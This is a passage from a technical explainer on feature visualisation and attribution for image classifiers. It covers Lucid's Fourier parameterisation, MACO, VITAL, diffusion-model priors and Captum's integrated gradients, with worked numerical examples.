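It contains 0.4 of the coarse pattern and 0.05 of the fine one. The ratio of fine to coarse has fallen from 2 to 1/8 because the factor of 1/4 applies twice, first to the gradient for *f* and then to the effect of *f* on the image.

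The picture depends on the parameterisation as well as on the unit. Both images activate the unit at exactly 2.0, but someone who saw only the pixel version would probably describe a stripe detector, while someone who saw only the other would describe a brightness detector with a faint texture.

The general rule is short. If a matrix **A** turns the parameters into pixels and **g** is the gradient with respect to the pixels, a step of size η changes the image by

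η **A** **A**ᵀ **g**

For plain pixels, **A** is the identity matrix and the image moves along **g**. Any other choice stretches some directions and shrinks others, which is called preconditioning in optimisation.

Preconditioning does not change which image is best, provided the parameters can still produce it. If the four pixels must stay between −1 and 1, the highest activation comes from (1, −1, 1, −1), which is the fine pattern alone. Both sets of parameters can reach this image, but the scaled ones take longer, so a loop that stops early will show more of the coarse pattern. A real network also has many local maxima, images that no small change can improve. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) notes that changing the parameters alters how many starting points lead to each of them, so two parameterisations may end at different images even after very long runs.

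The optimiser also affects the balance of fine and coarse patterns. *Feature Visualization* used Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount. With a step of 0.1, the pixel version of the example would become (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which has no coarse pattern. The version with scaled patterns would become (0.125, 0.075, 0.125, 0.075), with a fine-to-coarse ratio of 1/4. This is consistent with a comparison in *Feature Visualization*, where a gradient step that limits only the largest change to any pixel increased the fine detail.

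### Fourier coefficients and separated colours

Lucid's standard parameterisation applies the same idea to a full-sized image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole frame to stripes one pixel wide. The parameters are the coefficients that set each wave's strength and position. Lucid multiplies each coefficient by a scale factor that is smaller for finer waves, then adds the waves together.

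*Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021), an adaptation of Lucid's code for TensorFlow 2, gives the exact scale. Apart from a constant factor, it is 1/*f*, where *f* is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. In an image 128 pixels wide, the broadest horizontal wave has a frequency of 1/128 and the finest 1/2, so the broadest gets 64 times the scale of the finest. To avoid dividing by zero, the code treats the uniform background as having the lowest nonzero frequency.

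Lucid uses this scale because photographs contain much more energy in broad patterns than in fine ones. The correlation between a pixel and its left-hand neighbour is also roughly the same everywhere in a photograph, which makes the Fourier coefficients roughly uncorrelated. Scaling gives them about equal energy, so a step of a given size in any coefficient produces a change of roughly the size found in photographs.

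Red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together, so Lucid stores three mixtures of them and converts these to colours with a 3-by-3 matrix based on the correlations in ImageNet. In ryanholbrook's copy of the matrix, the first mixture changes all three colours almost equally, which makes the image lighter or darker. The second raises red and lowers blue, with about a quarter of the effect of the first. The third moves green in the opposite direction to red and blue, with about an eighth of the effect of the first. A sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve, then squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. The matrix favours light and dark over vivid colour, just as the 1/*f* scale favours broad shapes, so a picture may understate a unit's preference for a particular hue.

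Pictures develop faster and look better with these parameters, although the researchers acknowledge that fair comparisons are difficult because each method needs its own settings. In Lucid's tutorial, channel 2 of mixed4a reaches an activation of 809 after 512 steps with plain pixels and 1,191 with Fourier coefficients and separated colours. So this change, unlike the transformations, reduces noise without lowering the activation.

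*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier parameterisation only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The score was still rising slowly after very long runs, which suggests that plain gradient ascent had not finished and that the difference is one of speed. But the parameterisation also seemed to reduce noise when the researchers turned off every other constraint. The four-pixel example shows how both observations can fit the speed explanation, because a method that only changes the speed of the search will still suppress fine detail if the search stops early. To test how much this matters for a particular unit, a user can set the power of *f* in the scale to zero in Lucent, which removes the preference for broad waves. If a channel's picture then changes from smooth shapes to stripes, the smoothness came from the original setting.

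### Images drawn by a second network

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point, (*x*, *y*), and returns its colour, (*r*, *g*, *b*). Running it at every point on a grid produces an image. To use one for feature visualisation, the software carries the gradient back through the image and adjusts the CPPN's weights.

The CPPN in Lucid's notebook has eight hidden layers of 24 channels and 8,451 parameters. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, about 18 times as many, so the CPPN cannot produce most possible images. Nearby points have similar coordinates and tend to get similar colours, which makes pixel-sized noise hard to draw. The notebook uses no random transformations. Because the coordinates are continuous, the notebook can train a CPPN at 224 pixels and then draw the same picture at 800.

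The results have smooth, glowing curves, and much of this style comes from the CPPN. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that deeper CPPNs draw finer detail, and that the activation function and normalisation also affect the image. The notebook illustrates this by drawing one channel of layer mixed4b with four activation functions. CPPNs can make striking images, but they are a weak basis for claims about texture, because changing the CPPN changes the texture even when the unit stays the same.

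Another parameterisation in the same article makes the picture more informative. An image for a single neuron gives no sign of which areas matter to the neuron and which are filler. The researchers added an opacity value to each pixel and placed the image over a new random background at every step. They then multiplied the original objective by

1 − mean opacity

which rewards transparency. Areas that contribute little should fade, while areas that the neuron needs should stay solid, because a random background would disrupt them. This is less useful for a whole channel, because its pattern fills the image.

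### Several pictures of one unit

Lucid includes the diversity term that brought out the cats, foxes and cars in channel 55. Defining "different" is difficult because two pictures of the same eye in different corners have few matching pixels.

Lucid compares the images by their Gram matrices, which researchers had earlier used to copy the style of one picture onto another. For an image *I*, let *a*(*x*, *y*, *i*) be the activation of channel *i* at position (*x*, *y*) in a chosen layer. The entry for channels *i* and *j* is

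*G*ᵢⱼ(*I*) = Σ *a*(*x*, *y*, *i*) *a*(*x*, *y*, *j*) over all positions

The entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are. The diversity term is then

*D* = − Σ ⟨*G*(*I*), *G*(*J*)⟩ / (‖*G*(*I*)‖ ‖*G*(*J*)‖) over all ordered pairs of different images *I* and *J*

where ⟨*G*(*I*), *G*(*J*)⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds them up. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for two matrices with the same proportions. Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for leather. Two images that contain the same patch of fur in different places have identical Gram matrices, with a similarity of 1. If one image activates only the fur channel and the other only the leather channel, the similarity is 0. To raise *D*, the images have to differ in what they contain, and moving the contents around does not help.

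Lucid's example generates four images for channel 9 of layer mixed5a and subtracts 100 times their similarity from the channel's activation. In *Feature Visualization*, the images for this channel show several types of ball. This similarity penalty was more useful for channel 143 of mixed4a. A single generated image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the researchers changed their description to fur texture. Photographs that activated the channel were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Testing a description from generated images against real ones gives better evidence than using either alone.

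The weight of 100 has no special justification. Rewarding differences between images can bring in unrelated objects and make the images vary in unnatural ways. For example, the pictures for the ball channel do not divide neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, as sorted photographs would. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) also searched for batches of images that strongly activated a unit while differing as much as possible. In early layers of the VGG-19 classifier, they found some units with almost perfect phase invariance, meaning that the response to a striped pattern stays the same when the light and dark bars move. This is a clearer use of diversity because anyone can check the result by drawing the stripes and shifting them.

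### Lucid's four parts

Lucid keeps the choices in the loop separate, so a user can change one without changing the others. A rendering function combines them.

| Part | What the user decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Which quantity to increase | A channel, a direction, a diversity term |
| Parameterisation | Which numbers describe the image | Pixels, Fourier coefficients, a CPPN |
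| Transformations | Which random changes the pattern must survive | Shifts, scaling, rotation |
| Rendering | How to run the loop | Optimiser, number of steps, when to save an image |

The shortest useful command is `render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")`, which specifies only the model and a target and uses defaults for everything else. Objectives support arithmetic, so a user can add two channels, weight each one, or subtract a penalty. Total variation and diversity therefore need no special code in the optimisation loop. A parameterisation is a function that returns an image, and the renderer does not depend on how the function produces it.

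Lucid's notebook on blending two channels shows why the separation is useful. Its objectives shift gradually from one channel to the other across a row of images. When each image has independent parameters, eyes and other landmarks change position between neighbouring images, which hides the effect of the changing objective. In an intermediate test, all the images share one set of parameters and come out identical despite their different objectives. The final version builds each image from its own Fourier coefficients plus several low-resolution images shared across the row. This keeps the landmarks roughly in place while using the same series of objectives as before.

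Later libraries copied much of this design. Lucent has modules with the same names and many of the same functions. Xplique, a TensorFlow 2 library, also lets users combine weighted objectives and works in frequency space, according to its documentation page, *Feature Visualization*. Salesforce's *Feature visualization (PyTorch)* demonstrates the method in the company's OmniXAI library, with layers, channels, neurons and directions as objectives. Sparkier credits Lucid as the inspiration for *Luna*, another TensorFlow 2 package. Ecosyste.ms lists Lucid itself as archived.

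The libraries share a design, but their settings can differ. By default, Lucent rotates images by up to ten degrees, scales them by up to 10% and stops after 512 steps. The images in *Feature Visualization* were made with limits of five degrees and 5%, and with 2,560 steps. An image made with Lucent's one-line command may therefore differ from a published image of the same channel for reasons unrelated to the network. A fair comparison needs the same parameterisation, transformations, optimiser and number of steps, and preferably several random starts for each.

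## Newer constraints for deep convolutional networks and vision transformers

Lucid's settings came from work on GoogLeNet, and with them many later classifiers yield images full of fine, repeating texture that is hard to interpret. The problem affects deep ResNets (convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input) and vision transformers (in which every patch of the image can exchange information with every other). Newer methods use more information from real photographs. MACO uses their average frequency spectrum, VITAL uses the activations they produce, and others start from a generative model trained on huge numbers of photographs. These methods make the images easier to recognise, but they also make it harder to tell how much of an image came from the network under study.

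### Too much fine detail

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, which introduced MACO, measured what goes wrong when Lucid's Fourier parameterisation is used on a vision transformer. The researchers generated ten images for each of the model's 1,000 class logits, then averaged the strength of each wave across all the images and, separately, across ImageNet photographs. The generated images had much more of their energy in fine waves than the photographs did, an excess the researchers did not see in older networks such as VGG.

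They suggest that in very deep models the scale factor that favours broad waves no longer holds back fine detail. This is plausible, because it only slows the growth of fine waves and a strong enough gradient can overcome it, but they did not test the cause. Max pooling adds noise in convolutional networks, but it cannot explain the result because a standard vision transformer has none. The transformer's first layer multiplies each pixel by weights that depend on the pixel's place in its patch, much as the 2-by-2 filter did in the earlier example, so some of the fine pattern may start there.

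The paper probably goes too far in claiming that the Fourier method fails on modern networks however many transformations a user adds. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied Fourier coefficients and random transformations to ResNet50V2 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with 1,000 steps per image. For both networks, they report spotted red patterns for "ladybug" and orange-and-black wings for "monarch butterfly", although the transformer's images were more abstract and lacked clear outlines. They knew the class names when they judged the images and gave no scores, so this shows only that the method can produce something recognisable. The older techniques also remain in use on small networks; Flovik, for example, combined penalties with random transformations.

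### MACO fixes the magnitude and optimises the phase

Each wave in a Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Lucid adjusts both. MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation, writes the image as

*I* = F⁻¹(*r* e^(*i*φ))

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, *r* holds the magnitudes and φ the phases. It sets *r* to the average magnitudes of ImageNet photographs and never changes them. The software then searches for

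φ\* = arg max E[ objective(τ(F⁻¹(*r* e^(*i*φ)))) ]

where τ is a random transformation and E is the average over such transformations. Half as many numbers remain to adjust, and the user no longer has to choose a penalty weight or a scale for the waves. The researchers justify the choice with experiments on human vision, in which people recognised objects mainly from phase.

In the four-pixel example, the unit responded more to fine stripes than to uniform brightness, and Lucid's scaling delayed the stripes without ruling them out. Suppose instead that the amount of each pattern is fixed at a value typical of photographs, say 0.4 for the uniform pattern and 0.05 for the stripes. The software can then choose only whether to add or subtract each pattern. The best image is (0.45, 0.35, 0.45, 0.35), and further steps cannot strengthen the stripes. A full-sized image leaves much more freedom,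 because adjusting the phases can gather the available fine detail into one place. But if a channel responds to fine mesh across the whole frame, the mesh in its image will still be weaker than the one that would activate it most.

MACO uses two transformations in place of Lucid's ten. It adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and enlarges a random crop that covers, on average, 25% of the image. The published images took 256 steps.

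MACO also produces a transparency map with almost no extra computation. The software must compute the gradient for the pixels before it can find the gradient for the phases. MACO saves these pixel gradients, averages them over the whole run, and makes pixels with larger averages more opaque, so areas that the optimisation hardly affected fade out. Lucid's researchers had optimised opacity as part of the image, which took extra code and computing time. MACO's map doesn't affect the optimisation, only what the viewer sees, so it is sensible to look at the image without it as well.

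### What MACO's scores measure

The researchers compared MACO with the Fourier method on 500 images per network, each made for a different class logit. They used three scores.

The plausibility score is the distance from a generated image to the nearest real image of the same class, measured between their activations inside the network. A lower score is better.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images instead of single images. The software runs both sets through a classifier, often Inception v3, and records the activations near the end. If the sets have mean activations μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

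FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Two sets with the same means and covariances score zero.

The transfer score is the share of images that another classifier assigns to the intended class. The table gives the average over six other classifiers.

| MACO / Fourier | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | 1,473 / 1,815 | 1,097 / 1,817 | 1,248 / 1,837 |
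| FID (lower is better) | 231 / 250 | 242 / 258 | 313 / 318 |
| Transfer (higher is better) | 81% / 40% | 64% / 40% | 91% / 38% |

The first two scores favour MACO because they reward resemblance to photographs, and MACO copies its magnitudes from photographs. Even so, its advantage on FID is small. The transfer results are better evidence because MACO uses the same magnitudes for every class. Any information that helps another classifier distinguish a dog from an ambulance must therefore come from the phases, which the software optimises using the network.

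The researchers then removed parts of MACO one after another and tested what remained on FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. These scores are on a different scale from those above.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
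| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The two transformations make the images more plausible but cut the logit by more than half. The MACO paper describes this as an inherent trade-off, so a natural-looking picture does not produce the network's strongest response. The researchers add that a picture may need to depart from the spectrum of photographs to reveal a spurious feature, and would then score worse on their measures.

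The table also suggests that MACO's magnitude constraint contributes less than its random crops. Without transformations, MACO scores slightly better than the Fourier method on plausibility and slightly worse on FID. The constraint may still help the transformations work, but testing this would require running the Fourier method with MACO's two transformations.

### VITAL matches activations instead of maximising one

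*VITAL* replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations, in several layers, have the same distribution as those of chosen reference images. For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

The matching works separately on each channel:

1. Run the reference images through the network, sort each one's activations from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists.
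2. Run the generated image through the network and rank its activations.
3. Give each position the value with the same rank in the averaged list as its target.
4. Change the image to reduce the mean squared difference between activations and targets.

Suppose a channel has four positions. The references have sorted activations of (0, 0, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 1, 5), which average (0, 0, 1, 4). The generated image has activations of (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The highest value, 0.9, gets the target 4, the next highest gets 1, and the other two get 0. The targets are therefore (0, 4, 0, 1), and the loss is

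(0.2² + 3.1² + 0.1² + 0.6²) / 4 = 2.505

The references activate the channel strongly in only one of the four places, so an image that did so in all four would have a high loss. This is how VITAL discourages repeating patterns. However, the loss does not specify which place should be active, and the method often handles complex layouts poorly. VITAL lists an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner among its failures.

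For hidden units, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a unit's activation backwards through the network. If a unit detects birds' beaks, many of its reference patches may also contain grass. Other channels respond to the grass, but their relevance to the beak unit should be low, so the grass should fade from the image. The published class images do not use this weighting by default. In a test on "agaric", a kind of mushroom, adding the weighting left mainly the cap in the image.

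The loss also includes small penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. Generating a class image takes about 40 seconds, including the work on the references, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. Visualising a hidden unit takes two to three minutes.

### VITAL's results

*VITAL* reports results for three images per ImageNet class. One of its measures uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching vectors to images and their captions. The researchers put each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a …" and averaged the phrases' vectors. CLIP assigned each generated image to the class whose average vector was closest to the image's own. In the table, "Own" is the share of images that the visualised network assigns to the intended class, and FID uses ResNet50's activations throughout.

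| | ResNet50: Own | FID | CLIP | ViT-L-16: Own | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% | – | – | 64.8% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% | 25.3% | 448 | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% | 44.3% | 372 | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% | – | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% | 99.8% | 128 | 68.2% |

DeepInversion (Yin et al., 2020) lies between MACO and VITAL in what it takes from real data. It raises the class logit while keeping each channel's mean and variance close to the values stored in the network's batch normalisation layers during training. Standard vision transformers store no such values, so the method does not work on them. The results also depend heavily on batch size. CLIP recognises 29.9% of the images made for ResNet50 in batches of 64, but only 4.7% of those made one at a time. ResNet50 still classifies all of the latter as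 intended, so a network's own classification is almost no guide to whether an image is readable.

MACO's results in the newer comparison are hard to reconcile with those in its own paper. Other classifiers recognised 91% of the images made for a ResNet in the MACO paper, but in the newer comparison ResNet50 recognises only 29.4% of the images made for it. The two ResNets differ, and the image size was 512 pixels in the first paper and 224 in the second. At 1,024 pixels the share falls to 2.1%. MACO's crops may be part of the reason. Optimising over crops favours images in which any quarter activates the unit, so a network that sees the whole image gets many small copies of the pattern. The Fourier baseline in this comparison also used MACO's settings instead of Lucid's transformations, so the table does not test Lucid's full method.

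### How much of the score is built in

VITAL's loss for class images consists of the matching term and the two penalties, and does not include the class logit. The class affects the images only through the choice of photographs.

For ResNet50, the "Own" score follows almost automatically. The network averages each channel of its last block over all positions and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the averages:

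*S*ₖ = *b*ₖ + Σ *w*ₖ(*z*) · mean of *a*(*x*, *y*, *z*) over positions

where *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are fixed weights. VITAL matches the distribution of every channel in that block. Two channels with the same distribution have the same mean, so a perfect match would give the generated image exactly the average logits of the 50 photographs. If the network classifies most of those photographs correctly, it will very probably classify the generated image correctly too. The 99.9% shows that the optimisation worked and says little about the class unit.

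FID for ResNet50 has a similar problem, because it compares these same channel averages. When the researchers visualised four other networks and still measured FID with ResNet50, VITAL scored between 79 and 174, compared with 59 for ResNet50 itself. MACO scored between 281 and 419 on the same four networks. VITAL's lead is therefore real, but the ResNet50 figure probably overstates it.

CLIP had no part in generating the images, so its score is more independent. But the reference photographs show the class that CLIP has to name. DeepInversion's stored statistics cover all classes together, and CLIP recognises less than half as many of its images. A further experiment bears on this directly. The researchers added photographs of other classes to the references for ResNet50:

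| Wrong photographs added | Own | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 73 | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 87 | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 113 | 47.3% |

The researchers present this as evidence of robustness, but only the photographs changed between rows, while the network and its class units stayed the same. A method that showed only what the unit responds to would have produced the same picture each time. The images lost coherence when the researchers chose references without regard to the class or the unit, so VITAL depends on someone choosing suitable photographs. Photographs from the test set worked nearly as well as training images, with a CLIP score of 61.6%, so the method does not require images that the network has memorised.

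A VITAL class image is therefore best read as a summary of what the network's layers preserve about a set of photographs. It helps show what the matched layers discard, since that should be missing from the picture, but it is weak evidence about what the class unit requires. In 2015, Google's engineers suspected that their network's representation of a dumbbell always included an arm. VITAL would produce an arm if the reference photographs contained arms, whether or not the logit depended on them. A good control would be to use photographs of an object that the network never learned to classify. If the result were just as recognisable, the picture would depend little on any class unit.

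Hidden units are a better case for VITAL because the relevance weights depend on the target. For 90 hidden units in ResNet50, the researchers measured the chance that a generated image activates the unit more than one of the 50 real images that activate it most. This was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL's images therefore activate their targets, although its loss does not directly reward activation. They still have the main weakness of maximally activating examples, because only the relevance weights can separate things that always appear together in the reference images.

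Depending on references can also be useful. The researchers sorted the top patches for a polysemantic channel into clusters and generated an image from each. For channel 1524 in ResNet50, this produced separate pictures of a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a bird. Users will not be misled if they treat these pictures as summaries of three groups of real patches.

### Generative models as priors

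With a GAN prior, the generator may add details of its own or be unable to produce what the unit responds to. Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which carry the same risks. They produce an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produce images that activate a chosen unit. The search takes about ten minutes per class. Because the prompt is readable, the user gets a description as well as a picture.

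The test covered 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images each, and compared the optimised prompts with a baseline that used only the class name. Half the classes had features that people had labelled as core, meaning part of the object, and half had spurious ones, such as a typical background. For the core classes, the optimised prompts scored 87.9 and the class names 86.4. The generator could already depict the objects from their names, so the classifier contributed almost nothing. For the spurious classes, the scores were 63.0 and 43.1. This difference is more informative because a class name alone does not specify which background the classifier relies on. However, the scores varied widely between classes.

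Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether the generator's biases affect the result by putting a misleading word in the starting prompt, such as "lion" for the tiger class. The search still recovered features of the right class, so it can overcome a misleading start. However, this test does not show which details of the final picture matter to the classifier, because Stable Diffusion fills in whatever the prompt leaves open.

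Words are a poor fit for many hidden features. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried DEXTER on a feature from a transcoder, a close relative of a sparse autoencoder, trained on the vision model DINOv3. Its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. At each denoising step it predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation, and moves the image slightly in that direction. The aim is to draw images with probability

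*q*(*I*) ∝ *p*(*I*) exp(β *s*(*I*))

where *p*(*I*) is how likely the diffusion model is to draw the image unaided, *s*(*I*) is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the guidance. Of all the ways to reach a given average activation, this one stays closest to the diffusion model's usual output. Suppose 1% of its images contain a tennis ball and activate a feature at 3, and the rest do not activate it at all. With β = 2, the tennis-ball images gain a factor of e⁶, about 403, and make up 80% of the results.

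If two images activate the feature equally, the exponential factor in the formula is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the prior *p*. A feature that responds equally to dogs and to a rare kind of fungus will yield mostly dogs if the diffusion model generates dogs more often. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the feature usually responds to in photographs, but a drawback for someone looking for unexpected causes.

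Zhou and colleagues argue that older regularisers are priors too. Maximising *s*(*I*) − λ*R*(*I*), where *R* is a penalty such as total variation, finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(*s*(*I*) − λ*R*(*I*)). The penalty thus acts as a crude model of what images look like.

In a test on 100 random features, where the methods produced similar activations, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer, an earlier prompt-based method. It matched DiffExplainer on a second measure. A diffusion model trained on photographs should do well on such measures whatever the feature. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, twice as long as MACO.

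Their other experiments are more informative about faithfulness. When they replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the first quality score fell to 0.48, and they concluded that users should interpret the pictures relative to the chosen prior. They also added a second objective that rewarded resemblance to a caption about a great white shark. As they increased its weight, the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A reference image had a similar effect to the caption. They intended this as a warning against mixing other goals into the objective, but it applies equally to any strong prior, because very different pictures can activate a feature to the same degree. A high activation confirms that a picture contains something the feature responds to, but not that everything in the picture matters.

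Varying the activation can show which parts of a picture matter. For one feature, weakly activating images from EnergyDPS showed green surfaces and court markings, and strongly activating ones showed a tennis ball. A single picture at the maximum would not have shown the connection with the court. Another option is to repeat the process with a different prior and trust only what both sets of pictures share.

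### Features inside a diffusion model

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised units inside the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model works on a compressed version of the image, so they optimised that version and decoded it at the end. For each unit, they chose denoising steps at which it was often active, because a unit may respond to different things early and late in the process.

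With Lucid's techniques alone, every test run collapsed into noise unless it began from a special starting image, made by artificially strengthening the target unit while the model generated a picture. This prior comes from the network under study, so it adds no outside knowledge of dogs or sharks. It could still bias the result towards what the unit causes the model to draw, which may differ from what activates the unit.

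Single channels produced mixtures of fur and animal parts, or noise, even at activations about three times their normal level. Several sparse autoencoder features gave clearer results. One produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The real images that activated it had no object in common but shared this diagonal layout, which would have been hard to notice from those images alone. The evidence is a small set of examples that the researchers judged by eye. For a feature that responded to human figures, the images at one of the three denoising steps stayed close to the starting image and reached an activation of only 1.8, against 6.7 at the best step. Comparing the finished picture with the starting one is therefore useful before treating it as a result of the optimisation.

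## How Captum assigns credit to inputs and to hidden units

Captum, the attribution library for PyTorch, offers two families of methods (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., *Captum*, 2020). Gradient-based methods use the slope of the output with respect to the input or a hidden layer. Perturbation-based methods alter the input and measure how much the output changes.

Every method explains a single number. For a classifier, the user selects that number by setting `target` to a class index, such as the one for "Pomeranian", and Captum scores each input by its importance to that output. As in feature visualisation, the result depends on whether the output is a logit or a probability.

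### A network with three inputs

The library's introductory page, Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, includes a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and three hidden units. Each hidden unit first computes a weighted sum:

*z*₁ = −4*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 2*x*₃
*z*₂ = −*x*₁ + *x*₃
*z*₃ = 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 4*x*₃

A ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero, so *h*ⱼ = max(0, *z*ⱼ). The network has two outputs, and the page explains the first:

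*F* = 1 − 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ − *h*₃

The example input is about (0.2961, 0.5166, 0.2517). It gives *z*₁ = −3.238, *z*₂ = −0.044 and *z*₃ = 3.149, so only *h*₃ is active and *F* = 1 − 3.149 = −2.149. If all three inputs were zero, *F* would be 1, so this input changes the output by −3.149. The task is to divide that change among *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest method, which Captum calls Saliency, is the gradient-based score that Simonyan and colleagues used:

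*A*ᵢ = |∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Only *h*₃ is active, so the gradient is −1 times the weights of *z*₃, or (−2, −3, −4). By this measure *x*₃ matters most. But the gradient does not account for the size of each input, and *x*₂ is about twice as large as *x*₃. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives −0.592, −1.550 and −1.007, which puts *x*₂ first.

Plain gradients need only a differentiable model and one backward pass, but they fail when a unit is saturated, meaning it no longer responds to further increases in its input. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though it raised the output.

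Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline **x**′ to the actual input **x**:

*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(**x**′ + α(**x** − **x**′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the input of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output.

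In the toy network with a zero baseline, every *z*ⱼ keeps its sign along the whole path, because each one simply grows in proportion to α. Only *h*₃ is ever active, the gradient stays at (−2, −3, −4), and the scores are

*x*₁: 0.2961 × −2 = −0.592
*x*₂: 0.5166 × −3 = −1.550
*x*₃: 0.2517 × −4 = −1.007

These match the scores that Captum prints. In a real network the gradient changes along the path, so Captum samples it at a number of points and takes a weighted sum. According to Captum's *FAQ*, it expands the input once for each point, which can exhaust memory. Using fewer points saves memory but reduces accuracy. Captum can also process the points in smaller batches, which is slower but keeps the accuracy.

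Integrated gradients works with almost any differentiable model. Its main weakness is that it relies on the network's responses to images along a path from a baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image and the input is a photograph, the images in between are dimmed copies of the photograph, and a network may respond oddly to images it never saw in training. Those responses count towards the scores as much as the response to the photograph itself.

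### Completeness

The three scores add up to −3.149, exactly the change in output. This property is called completeness:

Σ *A*ᵢ = *F*(**x**) − *F*(**x**′)

Captum can return the difference between the two sides as a "convergence delta". For integrated gradients on the toy input, this delta is about 0.0000002, which is rounding error. A large delta usually means the method used too few points or the software handled part of the network incorrectly.

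Completeness checks only the sum of the attributions, so giving all −3.149 to *x*₁ and nothing to the other inputs would satisfy it. A small delta therefore rules out some mistakes, but it does not show that the total is divided correctly among the inputs.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose that the baseline is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead of zero. At this baseline *z*₃ is 4.5 and the other hidden units are inactive, so *F* = −3.5. The actual input gives −2.149, so the change to explain is now +1.351. The gradient along the new path is still (−2, −3, −4), but the differences between input and baseline are different:

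| Baseline | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.592 | −1.550 | −1.007 | −3.149 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | +0.408 | −0.050 | +0.993 | +1.351 |

Changing the baseline has flipped two of the three signs and moved *x*₂ from the most important input to the least. Both rows are correct and complete, but the first compares the input with a baseline of zeros and the second with a baseline of 0.5. In the second row, *x*₁ gets a positive score because it has a negative effect on the output and its value is below 0.5. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a score.

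Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, the pixel's difference from the baseline. A black baseline therefore gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the classifier recognises a black cat by its fur. Captum uses a baseline of zero if the user provides none. Image classifiers often subtract the average colour from their inputs first, in which case zero means a muddy grey instead of black.

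One response is to average over several baselines, as Captum's DeepLiftShap does with DeepLIFT scores. GradientShap also averages over baselines, but it first adds random noise to the input. It then picks a random point between the noisy input and a random baseline, multiplies the gradient there by the difference between input and baseline, and averages the results. The introductory page shows both methods on the toy network with ten baselines very close to zero. DeepLiftShap gives almost the same scores as before, but GradientShap gives −0.154, −1.623 and −1.584.

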